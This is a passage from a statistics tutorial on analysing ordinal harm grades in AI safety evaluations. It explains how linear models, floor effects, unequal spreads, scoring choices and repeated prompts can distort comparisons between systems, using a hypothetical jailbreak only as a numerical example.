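In most of the simulations so far, a covariate either had no effect or changed the level of the grades. A linear model can also yield an effect that is absent from the latent scale. This can happen when one system's outputs are more spread out than another's, because two systems with the same latent mean can then have different mean grades. It can also happen when many outputs receive the lowest grade, because the same change in harm then raises one system's mean grade more than another's. The mean grades do differ in both cases, but it is a mistake to interpret the result as a difference on the latent scale.

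### Equal latent means, unequal spread

The thresholds are still 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, as in the running example, and system A still has a latent mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. System B has the same latent mean but a standard deviation of 2.

| Grade | Share for system A | Share for system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 16% |
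| Mean grade | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| Variance of the grades | 0.97 | 2.37 |

With 250 outputs from each system, the expected test statistic is about

T = 0.54 / √((0.97 + 2.37)/250) = 0.54 / 0.116 ≈ 4.7.

The t-test would be significant in more than 99% of such evaluations, and in about 84% with 100 outputs from each system. Welch's test and robust standard errors do not help, because this calculation already uses a separate variance for each system.

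The difference comes from the position of the thresholds. The share of outputs above a threshold θ is the share of a standard normal distribution above θ/σ, where σ is the system's latent standard deviation. Doubling σ halves θ/σ, which raises the share above the threshold if θ is positive and lowers it if θ is negative.

With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, these changes cancel. System A's shares above the four thresholds are 93%, 69%, 31% and 7%, and system B's are 77%, 60%, 40% and 23%. Each set adds up to 200%, and the mean grade is 1 plus that sum, so both systems have a mean of exactly 3. System B has more 1s and more 5s than system A, and these offset each other in the mean.

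Safety grades rarely have this symmetry. If more than half of a system's outputs are harmless and its latent distribution is normal, its latent mean lies below every threshold. A larger latent spread then raises the share of outputs above every threshold, and the scale has no grades below harmless to offset the increase.

The proportional odds model has the same problem. The odds ratios between B and A at the four cuts are 1.5, 2.4, 4.1 and 8.1, but the model would estimate a single odds ratio of about 1.8, with a test statistic of about 3.3 for 250 outputs from each system. A rank test would give nearly the same statistic. Zimmerman, in *Inflation of Type I Error Rates by Unequal Variances*, found that unequal variances substantially inflate the error rates of both the t-test and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney rank test for many non-normal distributions, especially skewed ones, even when the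 groups are the same size.

### False alarms, misses and inversions

The best-known warning about these errors comes from Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, which are questionnaire scales of agreement. Every article they found that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. The survey covered 68 articles, according to *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides.

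Liddell and Kruschke describe three errors. In a false alarm, two groups have equal latent means but different mean grades. In a miss, the latent means differ but the mean grades are equal. In an inversion, the group with the higher latent mean has the lower mean grade. The running example produces all three if B keeps its standard deviation of 2 and only its latent mean changes.

| System | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean grade | Share graded 5 | Error in comparison with A |
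|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.56 | 2% | |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2.10 | 16% | False alarm |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 11% | Inversion |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1.56 | 7% | Miss |

An inversion can also occur in real data. When Liddell and Kruschke compared the star ratings of two films, the t-test and a cumulative model ranked the films in opposite orders.

According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging several ordinal measurements does not solve the problem. This matters for evaluations that average several judges' grades. If the judges all use similar thresholds, the average has the same asymmetry as each judge's own grades.

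They also argue that no metric analysis can reliably detect these errors. Unequal standard deviations in the grades are not evidence of unequal spread on the latent scale, because near the floor a shift in the latent mean alone also changes the standard deviation of the grades. If B had a latent standard deviation of 1 and a latent mean of 0.55, its mean grade would also be about 2.10, and the standard deviation of its grades would be 1.30, well above A's 0.98.

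Their remedy is the ordered-probit model, a cumulative model with a normal latent distribution. It can separate level from spread when the groups share thresholds but have their own means and standard deviations. The model converts each cumulative share of a system's grades into the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, 69% of A's outputs have grade 1, so A's first point is 0.5. A's four points are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and B's are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. B's points rise half as fast as A's, so its standard deviation is twice as large. Plotting B's points against A's gives a straight line through the origin, so the latent means are equal. In the case of the miss, B's points are 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. They still rise half as fast as A's, but the line implies a latent mean of −1 for B.

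With 250 outputs from each system, separating the two gives B's latent mean a standard error of about 0.2, roughly twice what it would be if the analyst could assume equal spreads. The estimate is also an extrapolation. All four thresholds lie above both latent means, so the grades describe only the upper part of each distribution. They don't distinguish among the 60% to 69% of outputs in the lowest grade, so the estimate depends on the model's assumption of a normal curve.

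Other distributions fit almost as well. Suppose 86% of B's outputs come from the same distribution as A's and the remaining 14% are complete failures with grade 5. The shares would be about 59%, 13%, 8%, 4% and 16%. These are close enough to B's shares in the first table that an evaluator with 250 outputs could easily confuse this case with one where B has the same average behaviour as A but more variation. The two cases are different accounts of the system, and only the second implies equal latent means.

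### Covariates that change only the spread

The main results of Inerle and colleagues favour the linear and proportional odds models, but an appendix covers the case that Liddell and Kruschke warn about, in which a covariate affects the spread of the grades but not their level (β = 0, γ = 1). The effect on spread was strong. In the location-scale data, outputs one standard deviation above average on the covariate had 2.7 times the latent standard deviation of outputs one standard deviation below average. The table shows the results of the tests for an effect on level.

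| Model that generated the data | Distribution | Linear model | Proportional odds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-shift | Uniform | Kept the 5% level | Close to 5% |
| Location-shift | Skewed | Inflated, but less than the other models | Inflated |
| Location-shift | Unstructured | Inflated | Inflated |
| Location-scale | Uniform | Generally close to 5% | Generally close to 5% |
| Location-scale | Skewed | About 100% | About 100% |
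| Location-scale | Unstructured | Inflated | Slightly inflated |

The pattern agrees with the calculation for systems A and B. In the uniform setting, the thresholds lie symmetrically around the centre of the latent scale, so a change in spread leaves the mean grade almost unchanged. In the skewed setting, most of them lie on one side, so the mean grade changes with the spread.

As the large-sample argument predicts, more data do not lower the inflated type I error rate. Inerle and colleagues report that, under skew, the inflated rates for location-shift data did not improve with more observations.

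Fitting the correct model only partly solved the problem. For skewed location-scale data, the location-scale model did much better than the others, but its test of level also gave too many false positives. The unstructured setting was the only one where it alone kept to the 5% significance level.

Inerle and colleagues chose the skewed setting to examine Liddell and Kruschke's concern about means near the end of a scale. They conclude that the linear model's errors there were small compared with those of most other models. This is true for covariates that affect neither the level nor the spread. For a covariate that affects only the spread, it is true for location-shift data but not for location-scale data, where the linear model's test was wrong almost every time. Their recommendation of the proportional odds model is therefore safest when an evaluator has reason to think the systems have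 similar spreads, or when the thresholds lie fairly evenly around the typical output.

### An attack on two systems near the floor

A floor effect can mislead even if every system has the same spread. Suppose an evaluator tests a jailbreak on two systems that both have a latent standard deviation of 1. Without the jailbreak, the latent mean is −1 for the safer system and 0 for the other. The jailbreak raises both means by 1.

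| | Safer system | Less safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean, without and with the attack | −1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Mean grade, without and with the attack | 1.10 and 1.56 | 1.56 and 2.66 |
| Rise in mean grade | 0.46 | 1.10 |

The attack raises the mean grade of the less safe system by 0.64 more than that of the other system. In a regression with terms for the system, the attack and their product, this 0.64 is the coefficient of the product. Statisticians call this coefficient an interaction because it measures how much the effect of one covariate depends on another. With 100 outputs in each of the four conditions, the interaction in a linear model would be significant in about 88% of evaluations. The evaluator might then conclude that the less safe system is less resistant to the attack, although the attack moves both systems by the same amount on the latent scale.

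The safer system's rise is smaller because 93% of its outputs start below the lowest threshold, and many of them remain there after the attack makes them one unit more harmful. An even safer system would seem almost immune to the attack. If its latent mean moved from −3 to −2, its mean grade would rise by less than 0.01, and 250 attacked outputs would probably include only one or two above grade 1.

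Unequal spread can create a false difference between two systems, but a floor alone cannot, because systems with the same latent mean and spread have identical grade distributions wherever the thresholds lie. A floor distorts the size of real effects, so it produces a false result only when an evaluator compares one effect with another.

The choice of summary can also change which system appears more affected by the attack. The attack raises the share of outputs above grade 1 from 7% to 31% for the safer system and from 31% to 69% for the other, an increase of 24 percentage points against 38. But it multiplies the odds of a grade above 1 by 6.2 for the safer system and by only 5.0 for the other. A proportional odds model with an interaction would therefore tend to show the safer system as slightly more affected. The correct answer is no interaction, which an ordinal model gives only if it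 assumes the right shape for the latent distribution. The proportional odds model assumes a logistic distribution, while the example uses a normal one.

### Removable interactions

Psychologists have known of this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that when people's recall of a stimulus falls faster over time in one condition than in another, forgetting itself is not necessarily faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the probability of a correct answer. With two of the curves, the quality also declined faster in that condition, with the third it declined equally fast in both, and with the fourth it declined more slowly.

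*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two changes are equal in speed but not in time, and neither scale is wrong.

An interaction is removable if an order-preserving change of scale can make it disappear. The interaction in the jailbreak example is removable because both systems get worse under attack and the less safe system is worse in both conditions. Converting the mean grades back to latent means makes the two effects equal. If the attack made one system worse and the other better, the interaction would be a crossover, which is not removable because an order-preserving change of scale keeps the direction of each effect and so cannot make them equal.

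Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extended this argument. A design with two systems, each with and without an attack, yields three effects: the system effect, the attack effect and their interaction. The smallest of the three is never interpretable in terms of the latent quantity. In the example, the system and the attack each have an average effect of 0.78 grade points. The interaction, halved from 0.64 to make it comparable, is 0.32, so it is the effect that cannot be interpreted this way.

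Few researchers seem to know that a change of scale can remove some interactions but not others. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that no change of scale could remove. They also asked students and academic staff whether they agreed with conclusions drawn from hypothetical results. Only four of 100 respondents recognised that the interaction was removable.

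Many of the 66 interactions were borderline cases, in which one condition appeared to have no effect. No change of scale can remove such an interaction, provided the effect is exactly zero. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that a condition that is too hard or too easy can produce the same pattern, because small differences are very difficult to detect there. For example, the rise of less than 0.01 in the nearly immune system above would look like no effect, and the evaluator might take this as proof of a real interaction.

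An evaluator who knows the rough shape of the curve can sometimes still compare effects on the latent scale. With the thresholds of the running example and equal spreads, the mean grade rises increasingly steeply with the latent mean until it reaches 3. So if an attack raises the mean grade of the less safe system by no more than that of the safer one, its effect on the latent scale must be smaller for the less safe system. A larger rise for the less safe system remains ambiguous. Loftus derived similar one-sided rules for several types of curve.

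These rules assume that a single curve links the latent quantity to the measurement. A higher measurement then always means more of the latent quantity, so Loftus treats a simple difference between two conditions as always interpretable. When systems differ in spread, each has its own curve, and even the direction of a simple difference can be wrong, as the inversion in the earlier table shows. A crossover is no longer safe evidence either.

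### False interactions in large samples

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) studied how often a linear model detects interactions that do not exist. They simulated outcomes using two covariates, x and z, that did not interact in the data-generating model. For each configuration, they analysed 10,000 data sets of 250 to 1,000 observations.

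Their simplest case is a yes-or-no outcome from a logistic model, and it applies directly to the share of outputs above a cut-off. Write C = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z for the log odds of a "yes". The probability of a "yes" is approximately

1/2 + C/4 − C³/48.

Multiplying out C³ gives a term 6β₀β₁β₂xz, so the probability contains

−(1/8)β₀β₁β₂xz.

In a linear model with a product term, this appears as an interaction. When harm is rare, β₀ is negative, so if both covariates make harm more likely, the term is positive and the covariates seem to reinforce each other. The approximation is good only when C is near zero, so for rare outcomes the term is a better guide to the direction of the false interaction than to its size.

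Suppose the log odds of a harmful reply from a system are −3, and that a jailbreak and a long conversation each add 1. The share of harmful replies is then 4.7% with neither, 11.9% with either one, and 26.9% with both. The jailbreak adds 7.2 percentage points in short conversations and 15.0 in long ones, although it multiplies the odds by the same factor in both.

When x and z each had a coefficient of 1 and the outcome occurred in more than 75% of cases, the linear model's error rate was too high at every sample size Domingue and colleagues tried. By symmetry, the same applies to outcomes that occur in fewer than 25% of cases, as most harmful behaviour does. In the larger samples, the error rate was also too high for outcomes closer to 50%. With smaller coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75, the problem was milder in small samples. Logistic regression, which matched the way they generated the data,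 kept its error rate at 5%.

The bias did not depend on sample size, so larger samples made false interactions more likely to reach significance. Robust standard errors do not help, because the coefficient is biased, not just its standard error.

In a published study of major depression, the interaction between genetic risk and exposure to trauma was significant in a linear model but not in logistic regression. In the linear analysis, depression rose more steeply with genetic risk among people exposed to trauma than among those not exposed. On the log-odds scale, the lines for the two groups were parallel.

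Domingue and colleagues also simulated a continuous outcome with a floor, recording every value below a limit as the limit itself. Even fairly low levels of this censoring produced false interactions in the linear model. They estimate that nearly 10% of the observations in one published study of depressive symptoms were probably at the floor, compared with 69% of system A's outputs in the running example. A model that allowed for the floor kept the correct error rate, but the simulated data had exactly the form this model assumes.

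When a scale's steps are unequal and their sizes unknown, Domingue and colleagues offer no general correction and suggest considering an ordinal model. They also advise against treating a single study as conclusive evidence of an interaction unless its sample is very large and its measurement very good.

### When the difference in means is real

In the first comparison, B gives a severely harmful output 16% of the time and A only 2% of the time. In 10,000 conversations, that would be about 1,590 severe outputs from B and 230 from A. If the grades are accurate, someone deciding which system to release has good reason to prefer A, even though the two latent means are equal and Liddell and Kruschke would call the comparison a false alarm.

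The disagreement is partly about what the numbers are for. Loftus argues that the probability of a correct response is interesting only for what it reveals about some part of a theory. A memory researcher, for example, counts the words a person recalls in order to learn about memory. A safety evaluator often cares about the graded outputs themselves, because those are what users receive. For that purpose, a difference in mean grade is a real finding, although its size depends on the value assigned to each grade.

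The error is in reporting the result as a change in typical behaviour, for example by writing that B's replies are "generally more harmful". Two versions of B with almost the same mean grade illustrate what this wording leaves out.

| | Shifted B | More variable B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean and standard deviation | 0.55 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Mean grade | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Share graded 1 | 48% | 60% |
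| Share graded 5 | 7% | 16% |

The shifted system is somewhat worse than A throughout, so its developer might look for a general cause, such as a change in how it was trained to refuse. The more variable system behaves acceptably in most conversations and very badly in some, so it makes more sense to look for what the bad conversations have in common. Reporting the share of outputs above each cut alongside the mean would let readers distinguish the two cases.

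The latent reading also matters when an evaluator wants to generalise beyond one rubric. Suppose a stricter rubric penalised much milder faults, with thresholds at −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. System A would then have a mean grade of 4.44 and the more variable B a mean grade of 3.90, which reverses their order. The outputs would be the same, but most of the thresholds that mattered at the harmful end would be gone, and B's many very mild outputs would lower its mean grade. The shifted B would have a higher mean grade than A under any rubric, as long as both systems share its thresholds. To claim that one system is more harmful wherever the thresholds lie, an evaluator therefore needs evidence of a shift, not just a difference in mean grade.

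The same distinction applies to the jailbreak. The linear model is a sensible way to judge where the attack does more damage. The attack raises the share of severe outputs from 0.1% to 2.3% in the safer system and from 2.3% to 15.9% in the other, so a safeguard that blocked it would prevent far more severe outputs in the less safe system. But the larger rise in the less safe system's mean grade is not evidence that the safer system's training made it more resistant to this attack, because the less safe system started closer to the thresholds.

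## Whether the conclusion depends on the numbers given to the grades

A rubric fixes only the order of the grades, so the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 fit it just as well as 1 to 5. Switching between them changes the relative sizes of the steps between grades, and can therefore change which system looks more harmful. Converting grades from a 1–10 scale to a 0–1 scale, as Petri's charts do, leaves the p-values the same because it shrinks every difference and its standard error by the same factor.

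Consider two new systems, E and F. E is usually harmless but sometimes does serious harm. F often does slight harm but never anything worse than grade 3.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| System F | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The next table compares them under three scorings. The p-values come from Welch's test, for 200 outputs from each system with exactly these shares.

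| Scores for the five grades | Mean for E | Mean for F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.90 | 2.25 | 0.04 |

If the steps between grades are equal, systems E and F are almost tied. If each step is twice as large as the one below it, E is significantly worse. If the step from harmless to slightly harmful counts three times as much as any other, F is significantly worse. Each test is valid for its own null hypothesis, that the means are equal under that scoring. An evaluator therefore can't use the type I error rate to choose which result to report.

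### When every scoring gives the same order

Let s₁ be the score of the lowest grade, dᵣ the size of the step at cut r, and Gᵣ the share of outputs above that cut. The earlier formula for the mean grade then becomes

mean score = s₁ + d₁G₁ + d₂G₂ + d₃G₃ + d₄G₄.

The difference between two systems' means is the sum of their differences in G, each multiplied by the corresponding step in score. Every step is positive when higher grades get higher scores.

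One system has the higher mean under every increasing scoring exactly when its share is at least as high as the other's above every cut and higher above at least one. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. When it holds, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. If instead the other system has the larger share above some cut, an evaluator can make the step at that cut so large that its term outweighs all the rest, which gives the other system the higher mean.

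For E and F, the difference in means is

−0.20d₁ + 0.10d₂ + 0.10d₃ + 0.05d₄.

The signs differ, so neither system dominates. If the upper three steps equal 1, E has the higher mean only when the first step is below 1.25.

In the running example, B has a larger share than A above every cut, so B dominates A and no scoring can make A look worse than B. A pure shift on the latent scale always produces dominance. So do proportional odds, because the odds ratio is then on the same side of 1 at every cut.

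Where dominance fails, a modest assumption about the steps may still determine which mean is higher. Suppose the steps never shrink towards the severe end, so that d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃ ≤ d₄. Any such scoring consists of an equal step at all four cuts, plus zero or more added at the upper three, the upper two and the top one, so it is enough to sum the differences in G over each of these four groups. For E minus F, the sums are 0.05, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. All are positive, so E has the higher mean under every scoring of this kind. The assumption seems natural for harm, but it may not suit a scale like Petri's, where the step from 1 to 2 separates absence from presence.

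The dominance condition also extends to regressions with several covariates. An evaluator can fit a separate linear regression for each cut between grades, where the outcome is whether the grade is above the cut. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) prove in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that a covariate's coefficient in a linear regression on the scored grades keeps its sign under every increasing scoring exactly when its coefficients in these separate regressions all have the same sign. A five-point rubric has four cuts, so the check takes four extra regressions.

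Dominance in a sample does not prove dominance in the systems. With 100 outputs each from A and B, A has more severe outputs than B by chance in about 8% of evaluations, although B dominates. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, therefore compare how well four models predict the data: no difference, a constant shift, dominance in any form, and no restriction. They argue that researchers should establish dominance before interpreting a difference in means.

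In one of their examples, a survey from March 2020, more than 11,000 Americans rated how President Trump and their state officials were responding to the pandemic. Trump got more ratings of "excellent" (24% against 21%) but also far more of "poor" (32% against 8%). The data strongly favoured the unrestricted model, and Schnuerch and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to discuss who did better overall. That seems too strict, because Trump would have the higher mean only if the step from "good" to "excellent" counted about 15 times as much as each of the others. The crossing was still informative, because it came from mixing two groups. Republicans rated Trump higher than their state officials and Democrats rated him lower, with dominance in each party. In a safety evaluation, a crossing could similarly indicate that one system is worse on some kinds of request and better on others.

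### What a single cut-off leaves out

An evaluator can avoid giving every grade a number by reporting only the share of replies above a cut-off, but the result then depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off between grades 1 and 2, F looks twice as bad as E (40% against 20%). With a cut-off between 2 and 3, E looks three times as bad as F (15% against 5%), and F's many slightly harmful replies are not counted.

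A cut-off usually reduces power as well. The table shows the approximate power for comparing systems A and B at the 5% level, with 100 outputs from each. The t-test on the grades has about 65% power.

| Outcome | System A | System B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 or higher | 31% | 46% | 61% |
| Grade 3 or higher | 16% | 27% | 52% |
| Grade 4 or higher | 7% | 14% | 37% |
| Grade 5 | 2% | 5% | about 20% |

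The cut-offs that matter most for safety lose the most power. Lower cut-offs keep more power, but a common and unimportant outcome can then decide the result. Turner and colleagues give the example of the COVID-OUT trial, which tested three existing drugs in people with COVID-19. Its main outcome was whether a patient had any of four events: low blood oxygen measured at home, an emergency visit, hospital admission or death. The trial found no significant effect on this outcome, because the drugs did not affect the home oxygen readings, which were the most frequent and least reliable component. Secondary analyses found some evidence that metformin, one of the drugs, prevented the more serious events.

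A compromise is to take a weighted average of the differences over all the cuts. Turner and colleagues call the choice of weights inherently subjective. Choosing weights is the same as choosing a scoring because, by the formula for the mean score, a weighted average of differences in share is the difference in means under a scoring whose steps are proportional to the weights. The weights they propose, designed largely for statistical efficiency, are larger for cuts where the data are plentiful. With system A's shares, 81% of the weight would go to the lowest cut and less than 1% to the highest, which is the opposite of what most safety evaluators would choose.

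### The debate over happiness scales

Economists have argued about rescoring for years because many of them run regressions on survey answers about happiness or life satisfaction. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, objected that any increasing transformation of such answers is permissible, and gave examples of published results that were sensitive to which one was chosen.

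Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, went further and concluded that ordered answers can show which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold without assumptions about the latent distribution. Even a group whose answers dominate the other's may not be happier on average, because people who choose the same category can differ in happiness. In the previous section's first comparison, system B has twice system A's latent standard deviation and dominates A in the grades, but their latent means are equal. The grades don't record how much lower B's outputs are within the lowest grade, where they average −1.29 on the latent scale and A's average −0.51.

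An ordinal model does not remove the problem. Bond and Lang point out that unless the two latent variances are equal, an exponential transformation of the latent scale can reverse the ranking from an ordered-probit model. If Y* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of exp(Y*) is exp(μ + σ²/2). In the case that Liddell and Kruschke would call an inversion, A had a latent mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and B had −0.5 and 2. On the exponential scale, A's mean is exp(0.5) = 1.65 and B's is exp(1.5) = 4.48, so B is the more harmful system and the t-test's ranking is correct. We cannot tell from the grades which latent scale is right. Calling the t-test's result an error therefore assumes that harm is measured in units that make its distribution normal.

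Bond and Lang reversed the standard findings in nine areas of happiness research by using transformations they considered plausible. An empirical companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists the areas, which include the U-shaped relation between happiness and age and the effects of marriage, children and disability.

The main reply is that some transformations are far more believable than others. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) proposed testing whether an estimate survives a range of plausible transformations instead of all possible ones. Kaiser and Lepinteur developed this idea by measuring how far a scoring departs from equal steps:

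C = √(variance of the steps / largest possible variance),

where the scores of the lowest and highest categories stay fixed. C is 0 for equal steps and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale.

To find out which values of C are realistic, they surveyed 1,268 people in the UK about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In one method, they asked a random half of the participants to treat the scale as linear and compared their answers with those of the rest. In others, they compared people's ratings of their own height and weight with the actual figures, or had people set sliders to show how they used the scale. The estimates of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. The methods gave different results for which steps were larger, but all indicated only mild departures from equal steps.

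Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 72 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 3,163 coefficients of interest. About 60% of the results changed sign under some increasing scoring, but only about 20% did so under a plausible one. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost significance under plausible scorings, whereas about 94% of estimates significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under every increasing scoring. Ratios of effects were especially sensitive to the scoring. The estimated trade-off between unemployment and income, for example, could vary tenfold under plausible scorings.

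By this measure, the comparison of E and F is very fragile. The scores 1, 2.17, 3.10, 4.03 and 5, whose C is only 0.06, give the two systems equal means. But the range of C that is plausible for happiness may be too narrow for harm. The scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 have a C of 0.41, far outside that range, but many people would consider them reasonable for grades that run from harmless to severely harmful. The survey measured how people use a scale, whereas an evaluator who weights severe outputs heavily is judging how much those outputs matter, which no study of scale use can settle.

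The objection about hidden differences within a category is also less serious for many safety evaluations than for happiness research. If an evaluator considers all harmless outputs equally acceptable, it doesn't matter that some lie further below the threshold than others, but the choice of scores for the visible grades still matters.

### Linear and ordinal models fitted to the same ratings

Researchers sometimes fit both kinds of model to the same data, which shows how often the choice affects published conclusions. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate clips of live television. The captions came either from the broadcaster or from speech recognition, with or without a delay. Participants rated caption quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7, giving 4,832 ratings of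 each.

The team fitted three linear models and refitted each as a cumulative model, with terms for differences between people and between clips. At the 5% level, the two versions led to the same conclusion for 12 of the 13 effects tested. In both, for example, delay lowered the ratings, and did so more for broadcast captions, which had the longer delays.

The exception was a three-way interaction, which tests whether the extra penalty for delayed broadcast captions depended on a viewer's hearing status. Its p-value was 0.056 in the linear model and 0.018 in the ordinal one. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the team had corrected these p-values for multiple tests. The uncorrected values, calculated from the test statistics, would be about 0.008 and 0.002, both below 0.05. Interactions are also the effects most likely to change with the scale.

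These data were favourable to the linear model. Most of the effects were large, and neither end of the scale received more than 21% of the quality ratings in any condition. The models also agreed on understanding, where up to 37% of the ratings were at the top of the scale. That is still far below the 69% of system A's outputs that received the lowest grade, so the agreement is little evidence that the models would agree on data with a strong floor effect.

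Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, argue for using cumulative models in human-computer interaction research. They reviewed 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data treated the grades as metric. The count includes the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because it subtracts paired grades before ranking the differences. If the grades are scored 1 to 5, a change from grade 1 to grade 3 ranks above a change from grade 4 to grade 5. If they are scored 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first change is 3 and the second is 8, so the second ranks higher. The signed-rank test, which Arawjo recommends for small evaluations, therefore also depends on the numbers given to the grades.

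Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed an experiment in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality in one of four ways. The original researchers had used analysis of variance, a linear method that tests whether any of the group means differ. They found no significant differences in how useful participants considered the training, or on any of nine workload scales. The cumulative model also showed no significant differences in usefulness, but it did show significant differences on two workload scales. People who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who practised the task.

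This is weak evidence that the linear method missed real effects, because the two analyses asked different questions. The analysis of variance ran one overall test per scale, whereas the cumulative model compared each of three groups with the practice group. Over nine scales that makes 27 comparisons, and if no group differed, about 1.4 of them would be significant by chance. Syiem and Velloso also report that a rank test, which makes no metric assumption, found no significant difference in physical demand, and that the linear and ordinal confidence intervals for this scale differed only slightly. A fair comparison would have used either an overall test or the same pairwise tests in both models.

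A linear and an ordinal model can agree even when another scoring would give a different result. When they disagree, the ordinal model is not neutral, because it gives more weight to steps between common grades, as a rank test does. For 200 outputs each from E and F, a rank test finds F significantly worse (p = 0.002), while the t-test finds no difference. In these ranks, the step from grade 1 to grade 2 is 18 times as large as the step from 4 to 5.

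### Permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't require a normal approximation or a model of how the grades arise. The evaluator computes a statistic, such as the difference in mean score, for the actual data, then shuffles the system labels among the outputs many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of label assignments, including the actual one, that give a result at least as extreme as the actual result.

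The calculation is simple when severe outputs are rare. Suppose a judge gives only 1s and 5s, and the only four 5s among 100 outputs from each of two systems all come from the same system. The probability that a shuffle puts all four in one system is

2 × (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.12.

For the same data, the large-sample test described earlier gives T = 2.0 and a p-value just below 0.05. In the permutation test, a result this lopsided is significant only with at least six severe outputs (p = 0.03 with six).

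The method works with any scoring, as long as the evaluator chooses it before seeing the grades. An evaluator who cannot settle on one can compute the test statistic under several scorings and use the largest, both for the actual data and in every shuffle. This keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%, whereas running several scorings and reporting the smallest p-value would raise it.

This guarantee depends on exchangeability: every assignment of the labels to the grades must be equally likely if the null hypothesis is true. Systems with equal means but different spreads, such as C and D, do not satisfy it. With 400 outputs from C and 100 from D, shuffling the labels and comparing the difference in means gives about 13% false positives, the same as the pooled t-test. Using T instead brings the rate back to about 5% in large samples, because T allows for each system's variance.

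The design of an evaluation can also break exchangeability. If one system answered harder prompts, or if the judge model changed between the two sets of outputs, the system labels would not be interchangeable even for two copies of the same system. When both systems answer the same prompts once each, the evaluator should swap labels only within each prompt. If there are several transcripts per prompt, shuffling them individually treats related grades as independent, which can make the p-value far too small.

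## Repeated prompts, repeated samples and shared raters

Almost every error rate given so far assumes independent grades, meaning that once the system is known, one output's grade gives no information about another's. Safety evaluations seldom produce such grades. Evaluators sample several replies to each prompt, give every system the same prompts, and have one rater or judge grade many outputs. Some prompts bring out harm more easily than others, so two replies to the same prompt tend to receive similar grades. A t-test that treats every grade as independent then misestimates how much the mean grade would change with a new set of prompts.

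### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator draws k prompts at random and samples m replies to each. One grade is then

Y = μ + u + e,

where μ is the system's mean grade, u is the prompt's departure from it (the same for all m replies), and e is the remaining variation between replies. Let u have variance τ² and e have variance ω², so that a single grade has variance σ² = τ² + ω². The intraclass correlation is the share of this variance that comes from the prompts:

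ICC = τ² / (τ² + ω²).

The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between two grades for the same prompt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting it alongside accuracy, because it separates task difficulty from the agent's inconsistency.

Averaging m replies divides ω² by m but leaves τ² unchanged. The mean over all the prompts therefore has variance

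(τ² + ω²/m) / k = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The first factor on the right is the usual variance for km independent grades. The second is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates that variance.

If each system is graded on its own 50 prompts, with 10 samples per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the true standard error is √5.5 = 2.35 times the reported one. The test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 reported standard errors, which equals 0.84 true standard errors. A normal variable falls further than that from its mean about 40% of the time, and this is the type I error rate of the nominal 5% test. Each system's 500 grades estimate its mean about as precisely as 91 independent grades would.

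| Samples per prompt | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| 10 | 16% | 40% | 49% |

The design effect does not depend on the number of prompts, so with 5,000 prompts and 10 samples each, the false positive rate would still be 40%.

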